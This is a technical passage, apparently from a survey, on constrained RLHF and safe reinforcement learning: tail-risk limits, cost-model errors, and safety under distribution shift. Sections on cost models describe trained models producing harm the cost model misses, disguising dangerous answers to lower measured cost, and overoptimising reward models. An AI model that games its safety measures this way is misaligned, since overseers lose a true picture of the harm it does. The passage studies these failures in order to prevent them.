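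The condition on ατ matters because, when costs cannot be negative, their average limits how many responses can have high costs. By Markov's inequality, the share of responses with a cost of τ or more is at most μ/τ, or 6.7 percent in this case. When costs can be negative, the bound depends on how low they go. If no response has a cost below −B, the share is at most (μ + B)/(τ + B). With μ = 0 and τ = 30, this bound is 6.25 percent for B = 2 and 40 percent for B = 20.

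A developer can tighten an average limit by giving every safe response a cost of zero, rather than a negative cost that would offset the cost of harmful responses. With a limit of 0.3 on this average, at most 1 percent of responses can have a cost of 30 or more.

### Harm concentrated in one group of prompts

The model in the first example might fail on a random 5 percent of prompts. Or it might give severely harmful answers to all questions about medicine doses, which make up 5 percent of its prompts, and answer safely everywhere else. The average cost is −0.4 in both cases.

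Training can produce the concentrated pattern because λ gives cost the same weight on every prompt. At λ = 1, a response whose cost is 32 higher than the safe alternative's still scores better overall if its reward is more than 32 higher. If we ignore the KL penalty, training keeps such responses on prompts where the extra reward exceeds 32 and removes them where it falls short.

Separate limits for each group solve this problem for groups that the developer has identified. But several limits can each hold on average even if no region of the data satisfies them all, as *Everywhere Learning* (Boero, Hounie and colleagues, 2026) points out. For example, a model might break a privacy rule on half of its prompts and a violence rule on the other half.

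### Limits on frequency and on the worst cases

A *chance constraint* limits how often the cost may exceed a threshold: P(C > τ) ≤ α. It does not limit how far above the threshold the cost can go.

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst fraction ε of outcomes. When ε is 100 percent, CVaR is the ordinary average. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) describes its use in safe reinforcement learning, where the designer limits the CVaR of the total cost instead of its mean. In the first example, half of the worst 10 percent of responses have a cost of 30 and half have a cost of −2, so the CVaR at ε = 10 percent is 14.

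The table applies these measures to the first example and three variations.

| Costs of the model's responses | Average | Share above 0 | CVaR, worst 10% | CVaR, worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% at −2, 5% at 30 | −0.4 | 5% | 14 | 30 |
| 80% at −2, 20% at 6 | −0.4 | 20% | 6 | 6 |
| 99% at −2, 1% at 158 | −0.4 | 1% | 14 | 158 |
| 99.5% at −2, 0.5% at 30 | −1.84 | 0.5% | −0.4 | 14 |

All four models meet an average cost limit of 0. The first two fail a chance constraint that allows 2 percent of responses to have a cost above 0, but the third passes, even though its worst responses have a cost of 158. Only the last model meets a limit of 0 on CVaR, the average cost of the worst 10 percent of responses. Compared with the limit on average cost, the CVaR limit also lowers the permitted share of responses with a cost of 30 from 6.25 percent to 0.625 percent.

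A CVaR limit always implies a matching chance constraint. If the average cost of the worst 10 percent of responses is at most τ, then at most 10 percent of responses can have a cost above τ. Otherwise, the worst 10 percent would all be above τ, and so would their average.

Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, applied CVaR to the individual time steps of simulated robot tasks. In four navigation tasks, unconstrained PPO had average costs between 38 and 207 per episode, while the agents with a CVaR limit had zero cost. Reward fell from 24.3 to 2.6 on a button-pressing task and from 21.9 to 13.6 on a goal-reaching task, but rose on a box-pushing task. These figures are averages over only ten episodes. An agent that fails in one in twenty episodes has a 60 percent chance of completing ten without a failure,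 so the zero costs are weak evidence about rare failures.

### Dominance over a reference model

A developer who doesn't know where to set the threshold for a severe cost can instead use a *first-order stochastic dominance* constraint, which compares the new model with a reference model. The new model must be no more likely than the reference model to exceed any given cost. Equivalently, every quantile of its cost must be no higher than the reference model's. This prevents the tail from getting worse, but if 5 percent of the reference model's responses are severely harmful, the constraint allows the same rate in the new model.

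*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a fine-tuning method called RAD. RAD measures how much each quantile improves on the reference model, counting quantiles that get worse as zero, and requires the average improvement to reach a target κ. Suppose 90 percent of the quantiles improve by 12 points and the worst 10 percent get worse by 50. The average is 10.8, which meets a target of 10 even though the tail is much worse.

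Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the measure does not certify dominance, but report that the deteriorations typically approach zero as training converges. RAD can also weight some quantiles more than others. If all the weight is on the worst 10 percent and none of those quantiles gets worse, the CVaR of the worst 10 percent falls by at least κ.

They tested RAD on Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, using human preferences from the BeaverTails dataset. RAD had a target of 10 and Safe RLHF had a limit of −10, which were comparable because the reference model's average cost was about 0. A cost model rated answers to the BeaverTails test prompts, and GPT-4o-mini compared answers to adversarial prompts from HarmBench, a benchmark not used in training. The table shows averages over three runs for five of the seven weightings.

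| Method | Safe answers, BeaverTails | HarmBench against Safe RLHF: win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 55% | 12 / 20 / 68% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38 / 22 / 40% |
| RAD, weight around the 90th percentile | 88% | 40 / 29 / 32% |
| RAD, weight on the worst 10% | 97% | 29 / 47 / 25% |
| RAD, exponentially rising weights | 96% | 28 / 52 / 20% |
| RAD, weights rising with the square | 96% | 30 / 49 / 21% |

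The version that puts its weight on the worst 10 percent reduced unsafe answers from 7 to 3 percent but had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF, which is the kind of trade a tail limit should make. The reward model also rated it less helpful than Safe RLHF. On HarmBench, its lead over Safe RLHF was smaller than the variation between runs.

Safe RLHF used PPO while RAD used a different policy-gradient algorithm, so the two differed in more than the constraint. The equal-weights version is a fairer comparison because it uses the same algorithm as RAD. It did no better than Safe RLHF, which suggests that the extra weight on the tail helped. However, its safe share varied by about 5 percentage points between runs, which is as large as the gap between it and the best version.

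### A separate multiplier for every case

A *pointwise constraint* applies the limit to every case. In Boero and colleagues' version, each training example has its own λ, which rises while that example breaks the limit. Training therefore gives more weight to the hardest examples.

The correct multiplier λ for a case is the case's influence on the best achievable objective, divided by its probability, so a rare but influential case can need a very large λ. In one of Boero and colleagues' examples, the goal is to choose a number θ as close to 1 as possible without exceeding any x drawn from between 0 and 1, so the smallest values of x determine the answer. If values near zero are rare enough, the error shrinks only in proportion to 1/log N for N examples, and halving it requires squaring the number of examples.

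Capping λ makes learning easier, but any example can then exceed its limit at a fixed price per unit.

The experiment used a classifier trained to predict whether a team of AI agents would solve a coding problem. Most examples came from the MBPP benchmark and far fewer from HumanEval. Compared with ordinary training, the pointwise method with λ capped at 1 raised accuracy on HumanEval by 10.0 percent and lowered it on MBPP by 0.7 percent. The average loss on MBPP rose by 41.1 percent, mostly because the classifier became less confident in predictions that were still correct. These results, averaged over ten runs, support pointwise limits as a way to protect small groups of examples, but the task did not involve harm or generated text.

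For language models, Peng and colleagues' method, RePO, approximates a limit on every response with one number. It counts the cost of each safe response as zero and penalises the resulting average, which can reach zero only if no response is unsafe. On Alpaca-7B, 3.9 percent of RePO's responses were unsafe, compared with 9.4 percent for a published Safe RLHF model with a similar average cost. On Llama-3.2-3B, the unsafe share fell from 23.3 to 8.5 percent, but the average cost also fell from −6.92 to −12.43, so the comparison does not separate the effect on the tail from the effect on the average.

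### What stricter limits cost

Tail limits require more data than limits on the average. With 1,000 responses from the model in the first example, the estimated average has a standard error of 0.22, while the estimated CVaR of the worst 10 percent has a standard error of 2.2. Estimating the CVaR as precisely as the average requires about 100 times as many responses.

Training batches are small, so under a limit on the worst 10 percent, only about six responses in a batch of 64 contribute to the penalty, which makes the gradient noisier. Entesari and Fazlyab enforced a failure rate of 5 percent using batches of ten safety examples, where the measured rate is always either zero or at least 10 percent. They warn that sampling noise can cause violations and suggest setting a slightly stricter limit as a buffer.

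Lee and colleagues' method also has to learn the threshold where the tail begins. This adds another step size to tune, and each update of the threshold and λ requires a nearly optimal policy. Their training runs took 5 to 18 million steps. Pointwise limits add a λ for every example, and the earlier robot tests showed that a λ that varies by case can oscillate more than a single λ.

A language model usually gives every response some probability, however small, so no setting of its weights can meet a strict limit that rules out every unsafe response. Even if a model meets a pointwise limit on every training example, Boero and colleagues guarantee only that it will meet the limit on most new cases, which makes it a chance constraint on new data.

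### Which duality guarantees remain

The zero-gap theorem applies to constraints on averages. These include a chance constraint on single responses, because the failure rate is the average of a cost that equals 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

The theorem does not directly cover CVaR, because a mixture of two policies can break a CVaR limit that each policy meets. Suppose the limit requires the worst half of outcomes to have an average cost of at most 5. Policy A always has a cost of 5. Policy B has a cost of 10 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, so its worst half also averages 5. If a coin flip decides which policy to use, the worst half of the combined outcomes averages 6.25.

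Lee and colleagues avoid this problem by writing CVaR as the smallest value, over all thresholds t, of

t + E[max(0, C − t)] / ε

For a fixed t, this is the average of a modified cost, so the zero-gap result applies if Slater's condition holds. They leave open whether strong duality holds in general when t also varies.

| Constraint | Duality result |
|---|---|
| Average cost | Zero gap over all policies |
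| Chance constraint on one response | Zero gap, as for an average |
| Chance constraint on a whole episode | A bound on the gap |
| CVaR | Zero gap for each fixed t |
| RAD's dominance measure | No duality theorem |
| Pointwise limits | A bound that grows with the multipliers and the network's approximation error |

*Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) requires an agent to stay in safe states throughout an episode with high probability. *Strong Duality in Risk-Constrained Nonconvex Functional Programming* (2022) proves strong duality for a broad class of risk limits, but only in static problems, and leaves sequential decisions for future work.

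RePO uses a penalty that never decreases and stops at a cap, instead of relying on duality. Peng and colleagues chose this approach because strict limits are likely to fail Slater's condition.

### Can a redesigned cost do the same job?

Averages are easier to estimate. They also have better theory, which is partly why Paternain and colleagues replaced limits on the probability of unsafe behaviour with limits on averages. A defender of averages can also argue that such a limit works if the developer chooses a cost that rises steeply enough for severe harm.

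Entesari and Fazlyab show that a limit on average cost can, in principle, limit severe failures if the cost is exponential. If the average of exp(k(C − τ)) is at most α, then at most a share α of responses can have a cost C above τ. The constant k sets how steeply the exponential rises.

The first example shows how hard k is to choose. Suppose τ is 0 and α is 1 percent. With k = 0.1, a response with a cost of −2 contributes 0.82, so a model that gives only such responses exceeds the limit. That model meets the limit only if k is at least 2.3, but with k that high, a single response with a cost of 30 contributes about 10³⁰. The average would look safe until one severe response appeared, and λ would then jump to its cap.

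A ramp, max(0, 1 + k(C − τ)), is less extreme. With k = 0.5 and τ = 0, a response with a cost of −2 contributes 0 and a response with a cost of 30 contributes 16. A limit of 0.1 on the average then allows 0.625 percent of responses to have a cost of 30, the same share that the CVaR limit allowed. In general, a limit of α on the ramp's average guarantees that the CVaR of the worst share α is at most τ, and the best choice of k makes the two limits equivalent.

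A limit on a redesigned average can therefore replace a tail limit, but the average is no longer easy to estimate. A model exactly at this limit would give about six severe responses per 1,000, and the estimated average would typically be off by 40 percent. The best slope also changes as the model's costs change. At k = 10, the same limit allows only 0.033 percent of responses to have a cost of 30.

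Entesari and Fazlyab used a ramp to protect models during further fine-tuning. Their constraint allowed at most 5 percent of stored safe answers to lose more than 0.1 in log-probability. In one test, they trained Qwen-3.5-4B to classify the sentiment of film reviews, using data in which half the examples were harmful. Afterwards, 34 percent of its responses to harmful prompts were harmful, about the same as the 35 percent before this training. Without the constraint, 55 percent were harmful.

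The harmful share stayed between 30 and 32 percent as the permitted share changed from 1 to 20 percent, so this setting gave little control over the result. The main experiments corrected each gradient step directly instead of learning a λ. A primal-dual version reached similar accuracy on all three tasks but produced more harmful responses on two of them.

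## What happens when the learned cost model is wrong?

A multiplier enforces a limit on the cost model's scores, which can differ from people's judgments of harm. In Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues update λ from a moving average of those scores, so a harmful response with a low score lowers λ just as a harmless one with the same score does. Training also tends to make such errors more common, because it favors responses with high reward and low measured cost.

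### A harm that the cost model misses

In the earlier example, an assistant averaging x harm points could reach a helpfulness of 12x − x², and the limit on harm was 2. Suppose the cost model always scores a second kind of harm, such as overconfident medical advice, as zero. An average of y points of this harm adds 6y − y² to helpfulness, which is highest at y = 3. True harm is x + y.

If the cost model detected both kinds of harm, the best policy would have x = 2 and y = 0, because the first kind adds more helpfulness per point. With the faulty cost model, λ has no effect on y. In the table, training starts from that policy, and each round raises y by a quarter of the slope of 6y − y².

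| Round | λ | Measured harm | True harm | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 3.5 | 26.75 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 4.25 | 28.44 |
| 4 | 8 | 2 | 4.63 | 28.86 |

True harm approaches 5, which is two and a half times the limit. A developer would see rising helpfulness, measured harm exactly at the limit and a steady λ, all of which suggest a successful run. Even a limit of zero would leave y at 3, so a stricter limit would not fix the problem. Partial detection helps much more. If the cost model scored the second kind at half its true harm, training would settle at x = 1.6 and y = 0.8, for a true harm of 2.4.

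λ can also move harm from a visible form to a hidden one. Suppose an assistant can answer a dangerous question openly, for a reward of 10 and a measured cost of 10, or in disguised wording, for a reward of 8 and a measured cost of 1. Both answers do 10 points of true harm. Once λ passes 2/9, the disguised answer has the higher net score. Refusing, with a reward and cost of 0, would win only if λ passed 8, and λ never gets that high because the disguised answer already meets the limit of 2.

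### Rankings and absolute labels

Enforcing a limit requires scores with a meaningful zero point and scale, but human comparisons only show which of two responses is worse. Safe RLHF therefore also trains its cost model on labels marking each response as safe or unsafe. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) argues that the comparisons can overwhelm these labels. A prompt with k responses gives k labels but k(k − 1)/2 comparisons, so five responses give 5 labels and 10 comparisons.

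In a toy example, two responses are both safe, but one is slightly worse. The cost model scores the better one −0.9. The comparisons push the worse response's score up, while the safety labels push it down toward negative values. With ten comparisons and five labels, the loss is lowest when the worse response scores slightly above 0.1, which counts as unsafe.

The example works only because it fixes the first score at −0.9. If both scores can change, −8 and −4 satisfy both the comparisons and the labels, and the loss falls from about 6.9 to 0.3. Ranking therefore does not have to push safe responses across the safety threshold, although it may do so when labels are noisy or training keeps the scores small.

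Pandit and colleagues also found that Safe RLHF's cost model reacts to alarming words. It gave an unsafe score of 0.80 to a reply telling a novelist that nobody can realistically pick a lock without a lockpick, and 0.70 to a refusal that called social engineering "dangerous and unethical". They trained a replacement on 2,500 responses that people had labelled safe or unsafe, without using comparisons between responses. The new model scored the two replies 0.05 and 0.35, both below its threshold for unsafe.

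They then compared the two cost models on responses to 1,000 prompts. The responses came from Safe RLHF's language model and from their own language model, which they trained with the new cost model and a fixed penalty. Human experts checked the responses that each cost model classified as safe.

| Responses from | Cost model | Passed as safe | Humans judged harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF | 94 | 8 (8.5%) |
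| Safe RLHF | New | 786 | 72 (9.2%) |
| Certifiable Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF | 230 | 13 (5.7%) |
| Certifiable Safe RLHF | New | 898 | 56 (6.2%) |

The new cost model recognised far more of the safe responses than the old one did, but the responses it passed were no more likely to be safe. The same pattern of false alarms appeared on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that mixes harmful requests with harmless ones containing alarming words. On Safe RLHF's responses, the old cost model scored 0.07 out of 1 and the new one 0.91, close to the human score of 0.89. False alarms make a constraint too strict and reduce helpfulness. Missed harm lets a model exceed the limit unnoticed, and these results give little reason to think the new labels made such misses less common.

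The paper also shows why a cost model should not be used to evaluate the language model trained on it. On 120 jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get around safety training, the new cost model classified 106 responses from the language model trained on it as safe, compared with 22 from Safe RLHF's. When people compared the two language models on a broader set of 1,172 prompts, they preferred the new one for harmlessness 677 times and Safe RLHF's 455 times. The human preference is much less lopsided, although the two results are not directly comparable because the prompts differ.

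### When the order is right and the average is wrong

A learned cost model can rank every episode correctly and still cause the constraint to enforce the wrong limit. Suppose five robot episodes have true costs of 5, 10, 15, 20 and 100, and the limit is 20. A model that scores them −4, −3, −2, −1 and +5 ranks them correctly and gives a positive score only to the episode that exceeds the limit. The scores average −1, so the constraint appears satisfied, but the true costs average 30, which is above the limit.

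Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) argue in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* that this error is common because one accident often leads to others. A robot that hits one obstacle is more likely to hit another, so a few episodes have very high costs, while learning from rankings tends to produce a more symmetric spread of scores. They trained simulated robots with a multiplier on three versions of the cost: the true cost, a cost model trained as in Safe RLHF, and their own cost model. The table gives the true cost of the resulting policies, averaged over five seeds.

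| Task | Limit | True cost known | Safe RLHF's cost model | New cost model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 4.8 | 5.6 | 4.7 |
| Walker2d | 5 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.6 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 4.9 |
| Goal | 20 | 20.7 | 27.0 | 18.5 |
| Push | 35 | 36.2 | 41.9 | 34.9 |
| Button | 40 | 38.3 | 50.8 | 37.5 |

With Safe RLHF's cost model, the true cost exceeded the limit by 12 to 35 percent on five of the six tasks. When training used the true cost instead, the average was at most about 4 percent above the limit, so most of the excess came from the cost model rather than the multiplier. Another learned cost model was too restrictive. It kept the cost at 4.3 on the Button task, but the reward fell to −2.0, compared with 9.0 when training used the true cost.

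The new cost model pushes the scores of unsafe episodes above a margin instead of just above zero, which stretches the upper end of the scale. A margin of 1 worked best, and a margin of 2 made the robots too cautious. During training, the method collects some new labels and adjusts the margin until the predicted share of unsafe episodes matches the labelled share. Without the new labels, true cost was 22.7 on Goal and 37.5 on Push, both over the limit. The method assumes the labels contain no mistakes, a strong assumption for human judgements of harm.

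With Safe RLHF's cost model, lowering the limit also reduced the true cost, but it gave a worse balance of reward and safety. A developer with only comparisons and labels would not know how far to lower the limit, because the size of the cost model's error is unknown.

### Missed harm as training proceeds

In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) trained language models on a safety judge's scores and tracked the harm that the judge missed. The judge, a commercial product called Jev, gives the probability that a response is harmful. They fine-tuned two models with 7 to 8 billion weights for 300 steps, using one minus this probability as the reward on harmful prompts. The experiment had no Lagrange multiplier, but it shows how a model responds to a judge's errors.

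A separate classifier, Qwen3Guard, scored every training response without affecting the reward. Lee and colleagues counted a response as missed harm if Qwen3Guard classified it as unsafe and Jev passed it with at least 93 percent confidence. Between the first 50 steps and the second half of training, missed harm fell in all 11 runs, significantly in seven. In the main Llama run, it fell from 1.48 to 0.54 percent of responses to harmful prompts. Harm that Jev could detect usually fell faster, so the remaining harm was increasingly the kind it could not detect.

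Turning Jev's harm probability into a pass or fail reward, 1 for any response below 50 percent and 0 otherwise, reversed the result. Missed harm rose significantly in both runs, by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points. Over the same training, the success rate of HarmBench attacks fell from 28.7 percent to about 16.5 percent, so a developer who relied on the benchmark would have concluded that the model had simply become safer.

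A likely reason is that a pass or fail reward does not increase when the model lowers the chance of harm from 40 percent to 5 percent. Also, in 92 percent of the groups of responses to harmful prompts, all the pass or fail rewards within each group were identical, so those groups provided no training signal. The figure was 70 to 75 percent when the reward was the probability. The finding matters for chance constraints, which normally use a 0 or 1 cost of this kind.

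The falling numbers in the other runs may understate the risk in Lagrangian training. In those runs, the model earned reward on harmful prompts only for responses that Jev rated safe, so it gained nothing by helping with a harmful request. In Safe RLHF, the helpfulness reward applies to every prompt, and λ falls once the average cost is below the limit. Both differences strengthen the incentive to produce harmful responses that earn reward and that the cost model misses.

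Even the measurements of missed harm are uncertain. In two Llama runs, human annotators checked responses that Jev had confidently passed but Qwen3Guard had flagged as unsafe or controversial. They judged only 13.3 percent of these harmful, and they often disagreed with each other. But a second automated judge can't replace human annotators, because it can miss the same harmful responses as the first. Of ten responses that Jev confidently passed and the final human label marked as harmful, the much stronger gpt-5.6-sol and claude-opus-5.5 caught only one. Llama-Guard-3, an older safety classifier, missed 15 of the 30 harmful responses that Jev had missed in a standard test set. About three would be expected if the two classifiers' errors were independent.

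### Holding a score where it still means something

A reward model has the same weakness as a cost model. The 2022 study *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, by Gao and colleagues, showed that the gap between a reward model's score and true quality grows with the strength of training. The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports similar patterns even with DPO, sometimes before the first pass through the training data is complete.

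Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, used multipliers to stop each score before that happens. They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the wording matched a reference reply, and the other whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. They used an average of other automatic measures of text quality in place of human ratings.

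They first trained the model on each reward alone. As the reward increased, quality rose and then fell, and they called the turning point the *proxy point*. Because the two rewards are correlated, they also fitted a surface of quality against both rewards and took its highest point. This joint point worked better as a target than the two separate proxy points.

The most successful version kept the model as close as possible to its starting point while requiring each reward to equal its target. The multipliers could range from −1 to 1, so a reward above its target received a negative weight that pushed it back down. This version achieved higher quality than ordinary PPO with fixed weights and remained more stable when training lasted three times as long. Quality levelled off early when the targets were 10 percent too low, and setting them 10 percent too high led to overoptimisation.

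Finding the targets took ten training runs. A later version adjusted them within a single run by repeatedly measuring quality and moving the targets towards better results. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that every version needs some access to the true measure of quality. If human judges provide that measure, the developer would have to pause training periodically to collect new ratings.

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported less encouraging results from a retest with larger models in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*. They used a large reward model as the true measure and trained smaller ones to imitate it. The multipliers kept the small model's score near its target, but the true score kept changing, as true harm did in the assistant example.

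Dai and colleagues trace much of the problem to unfamiliar responses. They called a response unfamiliar if it contained a token that never followed the preceding text in the reward model's training data, as estimated by a language model trained on that data. The small reward model agreed with the large one on 76 percent of comparisons involving familiar responses but only 58 percent of those involving unfamiliar ones. Guessing would give 50 percent. Unfamiliar responses became more common as training went on.

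Their alternative gives unfamiliar tokens the lowest possible value. With this change, both scores rose together throughout training. The method relies on the reward model being right about familiar responses, so it would not help if annotators had consistently labelled a kind of harm as safe.

### Does a constraint only move the problem?

Ray and colleagues describe a general objection to constrained reinforcement learning. Reward functions that capture what people want are hard to write, and a constraint requires a cost function that is just as easy to get wrong. Critics therefore say that constraints only move the alignment problem from the reward function to the cost function. Much safety research instead tries to learn people's wishes from data, so that nobody has to write a safety specification by hand.

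They reply that developers can learn cost functions from human data too, and that separating costs from rewards may help. Besides their conjecture about transfer between tasks, they expect separate signals for "do" and "don't" to make safety requirements easier to learn and agents more robust in following them. They argue that a learning algorithm usually needs less data when it can exploit the structure of a problem, because it searches a smaller set of solutions.

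Safe RLHF later found that annotators gave more consistent labels when asked about helpfulness and harm separately, which lends some support to the claim about learning. More consistent labels should be easier to learn from, although annotators can agree and still be wrong.

The evidence on transfer is mixed. Jev reduced successful attacks on both language models in Lee and colleagues' study, and adding a helpfulness score on harmless prompts made Llama safer and more helpful than before training. So the same "don't" signal worked with different models and different "do" signals. But Safe RLHF's cost model did badly on XSTest, and the cost models in Li and colleagues' robot tests needed new labels as the policy changed, even though the task stayed the same.

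The conjecture compares two ways of learning, and none of these experiments tests that comparison directly. A direct test would train a separate cost model and a single combined reward on the same amount of human data, then reuse both on a new task. Until such a test shows that separate signals work better, their clearest advantage is that a developer can check the cost model alone, by asking people to judge a sample of the responses it rates as safe.

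## Does a limit met in training hold in deployment?

A limit met in training can hold for new prompts of the same kind, and a developer can test whether it does. It is much less dependable when users, patients or tasks change, because λ stops adjusting when training ends. In either case, the model can exceed the limit even if the cost model measures harm perfectly.

### New prompts of the same kind

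Training lowers the cost on the prompts it uses, often over several passes, so part of the reduction may be specific to those prompts. A model might learn to refuse a question about making a weapon but not the same question in other words. If the training prompts include unusually few dangerous requests, the measured average cost is also too low, and λ settles at a value too low for the full range of prompts. The estimation term ζ in Chamon and colleagues' bound represents both errors, and more data reduces them.

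A held-out test uses prompts that were not used in training. Suppose a model answers 700 of them and gives no harmful responses. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^700, which falls to 5 percent when p is 0.43 percent. The developer can therefore be 95 percent confident only that the rate is below 0.43 percent. At that rate, a million requests would produce about 4,300 harmful responses. One failure among the 700 would raise the bound to 0.68 percent.

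With no failures in n prompts, the bound is roughly 3/n.

| Test prompts, no failures | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Harmful responses per million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 700 | 0.43% | 4,300 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A test too small to measure rare failures may still be large enough to check a limit on average cost. If the cost has a standard deviation of 3 across prompts, the average over 700 prompts has a standard error of 0.11.

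The bounds in the table assume that the prompts are a random sample of what users will ask and that the judge catches every harmful response. If the judge misses half of them, the bounds double. Testing many versions of a model also weakens the result, as it did with saved checkpoints. If 20 versions each have a true failure rate of 0.43 percent, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one passes a fresh 700-prompt test without a failure.

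### A safety test that can reject the model

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, built a held-out test into Safe RLHF. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets aside some prompts for the test and trains on the rest under a deliberately pessimistic constraint:

average cost + K × standard deviation of cost ≤ limit

K = 4t/√B + 2t/√n

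B is the batch size, n is the number of prompts set aside, and t depends on the confidence required. At 90 percent confidence, t is about 1.28. A multiplier enforces this constraint in the usual way.

After training, the algorithm scores the model's responses to the reserved prompts and calculates an upper bound on the true average cost, which is the measured average plus t × standard deviation/√n. If the bound is within the limit, the algorithm returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can fall back on an earlier model.

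Suppose the standard deviation is 5, the batch size is 64 and the developer reserves 4,000 prompts. Training then aims for an average about 3.4 below the limit, although a measured average 0.1 below it is enough to pass the test. Most of the training margin is needed because the batches are small. The margin makes the model likely to pass and allows for training checking the cost repeatedly on the same data.

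Chittepu and colleagues prove that the algorithm returns a model over the limit with probability at most δ, which the developer chooses. Returning no model counts as safe, so an algorithm that rejected everything would satisfy the guarantee too. The proof has three main assumptions:

- The test prompts are independent samples from one distribution.
- The average of the test costs follows a bell curve.
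- Users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts.

Rare, extreme costs can break the bell-curve assumption. Suppose each of a model's responses costs −0.05, except for one in 10,000, which costs 1,000. The true average is 0.05, which exceeds a limit of 0. A test of 4,000 responses has a 67 percent chance of including no extreme response, in which case the model passes, even if δ is set to 10 percent. Chittepu and colleagues suggest Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative, which replaces the bell-curve assumption with a known range of possible costs. In this example it would add about 17 to the measured average, so the model would fail, but so would almost any other model with the same range.

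They tested the guarantee by running the method 30 times on the 1.5-billion-parameter model Qwen2-1.5B, with δ at 10 percent and 1,000 training prompts. None of the 30 models exceeded the limit on a large separate dataset. By the same calculation as before, 30 successes are consistent with a failure rate of up to 9.5 percent, just under the promised 10 percent. The runs also resampled the same data, so they were not fully independent. Every candidate passed the safety test, so the experiment did not show whether the test would stop an unsafe model.

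A second experiment compared HC-RLHF with ordinary Safe RLHF on Llama-3.2-3B, with one run for each of five limits. Both methods met limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met limits of −9 and −12. One would expect this result from training with a large margin, and a developer could give Safe RLHF a similar margin by lowering its limit.

GPT-4 compared answers from HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF to 100 new prompts. It rated HC-RLHF's answer more harmless 46 times and Safe RLHF's 29 times. It rated HC-RLHF's answer more helpful 55 times and Safe RLHF's 30 times. HC-RLHF's stricter constraint cannot raise the best achievable reward, so the gain in helpfulness probably came from imperfect training or chance.

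HC-RLHF still limits the average score from a cost model, so a model can pass even if it produces harmful responses that the cost model fails to detect. Chittepu and colleagues also warn that the guarantee can weaken if harmful prompts become more common or users rephrase them to avoid detection.

### When the mix of requests changes

A model that met a limit in training can exceed it in deployment just because the mix of requests changes. Suppose 90 percent of the training prompts are routine, with an average harm of 1, and 10 percent are sensitive, with an average harm of 11. The average across all prompts is then 2, which meets a limit of 2. If sensitive prompts make up 20 percent of requests in deployment, the average rises to 3, even though the model responds to each prompt as before.

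Lagrangian training leaves little protection against changes between training and deployment. Because λ falls whenever the model is under the limit, the finished model tends to be close to the limit, and even a small change for the worse pushes it past.

During training, λ would rise to correct the excess, but the developer normally releases only the model's weights. Harm in deployment then triggers no update, so a model that averages 3 points of harm keeps doing so until someone notices. The exception is a policy that takes a running λ as an input, like the one in the monitoring task.

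The final λ may also be wrong for the new conditions. In the original assistant example, helpfulness was 12x − x² and x was the average harm, so the correct λ for a limit of 2 was 8. Suppose the same behaviour now causes 1.5x points of harm. The released model has x = 2, so it causes 3 points. If the developer retrained it with λ fixed at 8, the model would settle at x = 0 and have zero helpfulness. The best policy within the limit has x = 1.33 and a helpfulness of 14.2. Producing it takes a λ of about 6.2, so a new training run has to find λ again.

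### Nine new patients

In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) measured how much less safe policies trained with eight algorithms became when they were used on simulated patients not seen in training. They built a simulator of blood sugar in people with diabetes. At each step, the policy receives information such as recent glucose readings, insulin still active in the body and past meals. It then recommends a dose of insulin, a meal, both or neither, and the simulated patient may not follow the advice.

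The simulator covers type 1 diabetes with an insulin pump, type 2 with a pump and type 2 without one, each for children, adolescents and adults. For each of the nine groups, Kwon and colleagues trained a policy on a single patient, because data about individual patients is often scarce. They then tested the policy on other patients without further training. Patients differ in how strongly they respond to insulin and how fast they absorb it, and the policy cannot observe either. A dose that suits the training patient may therefore be dangerous for another patient with the same readings.

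The table shows the percentage of time that glucose stayed between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), along with a risk index that penalises low glucose more heavily than high glucose. PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and reward constrained policy optimisation (RCPO) use multipliers, while the other five enforce the constraint differently.

| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, new patients | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, new patients |
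|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 82.8% | 74.4% | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | 20.3 | 20.0 |

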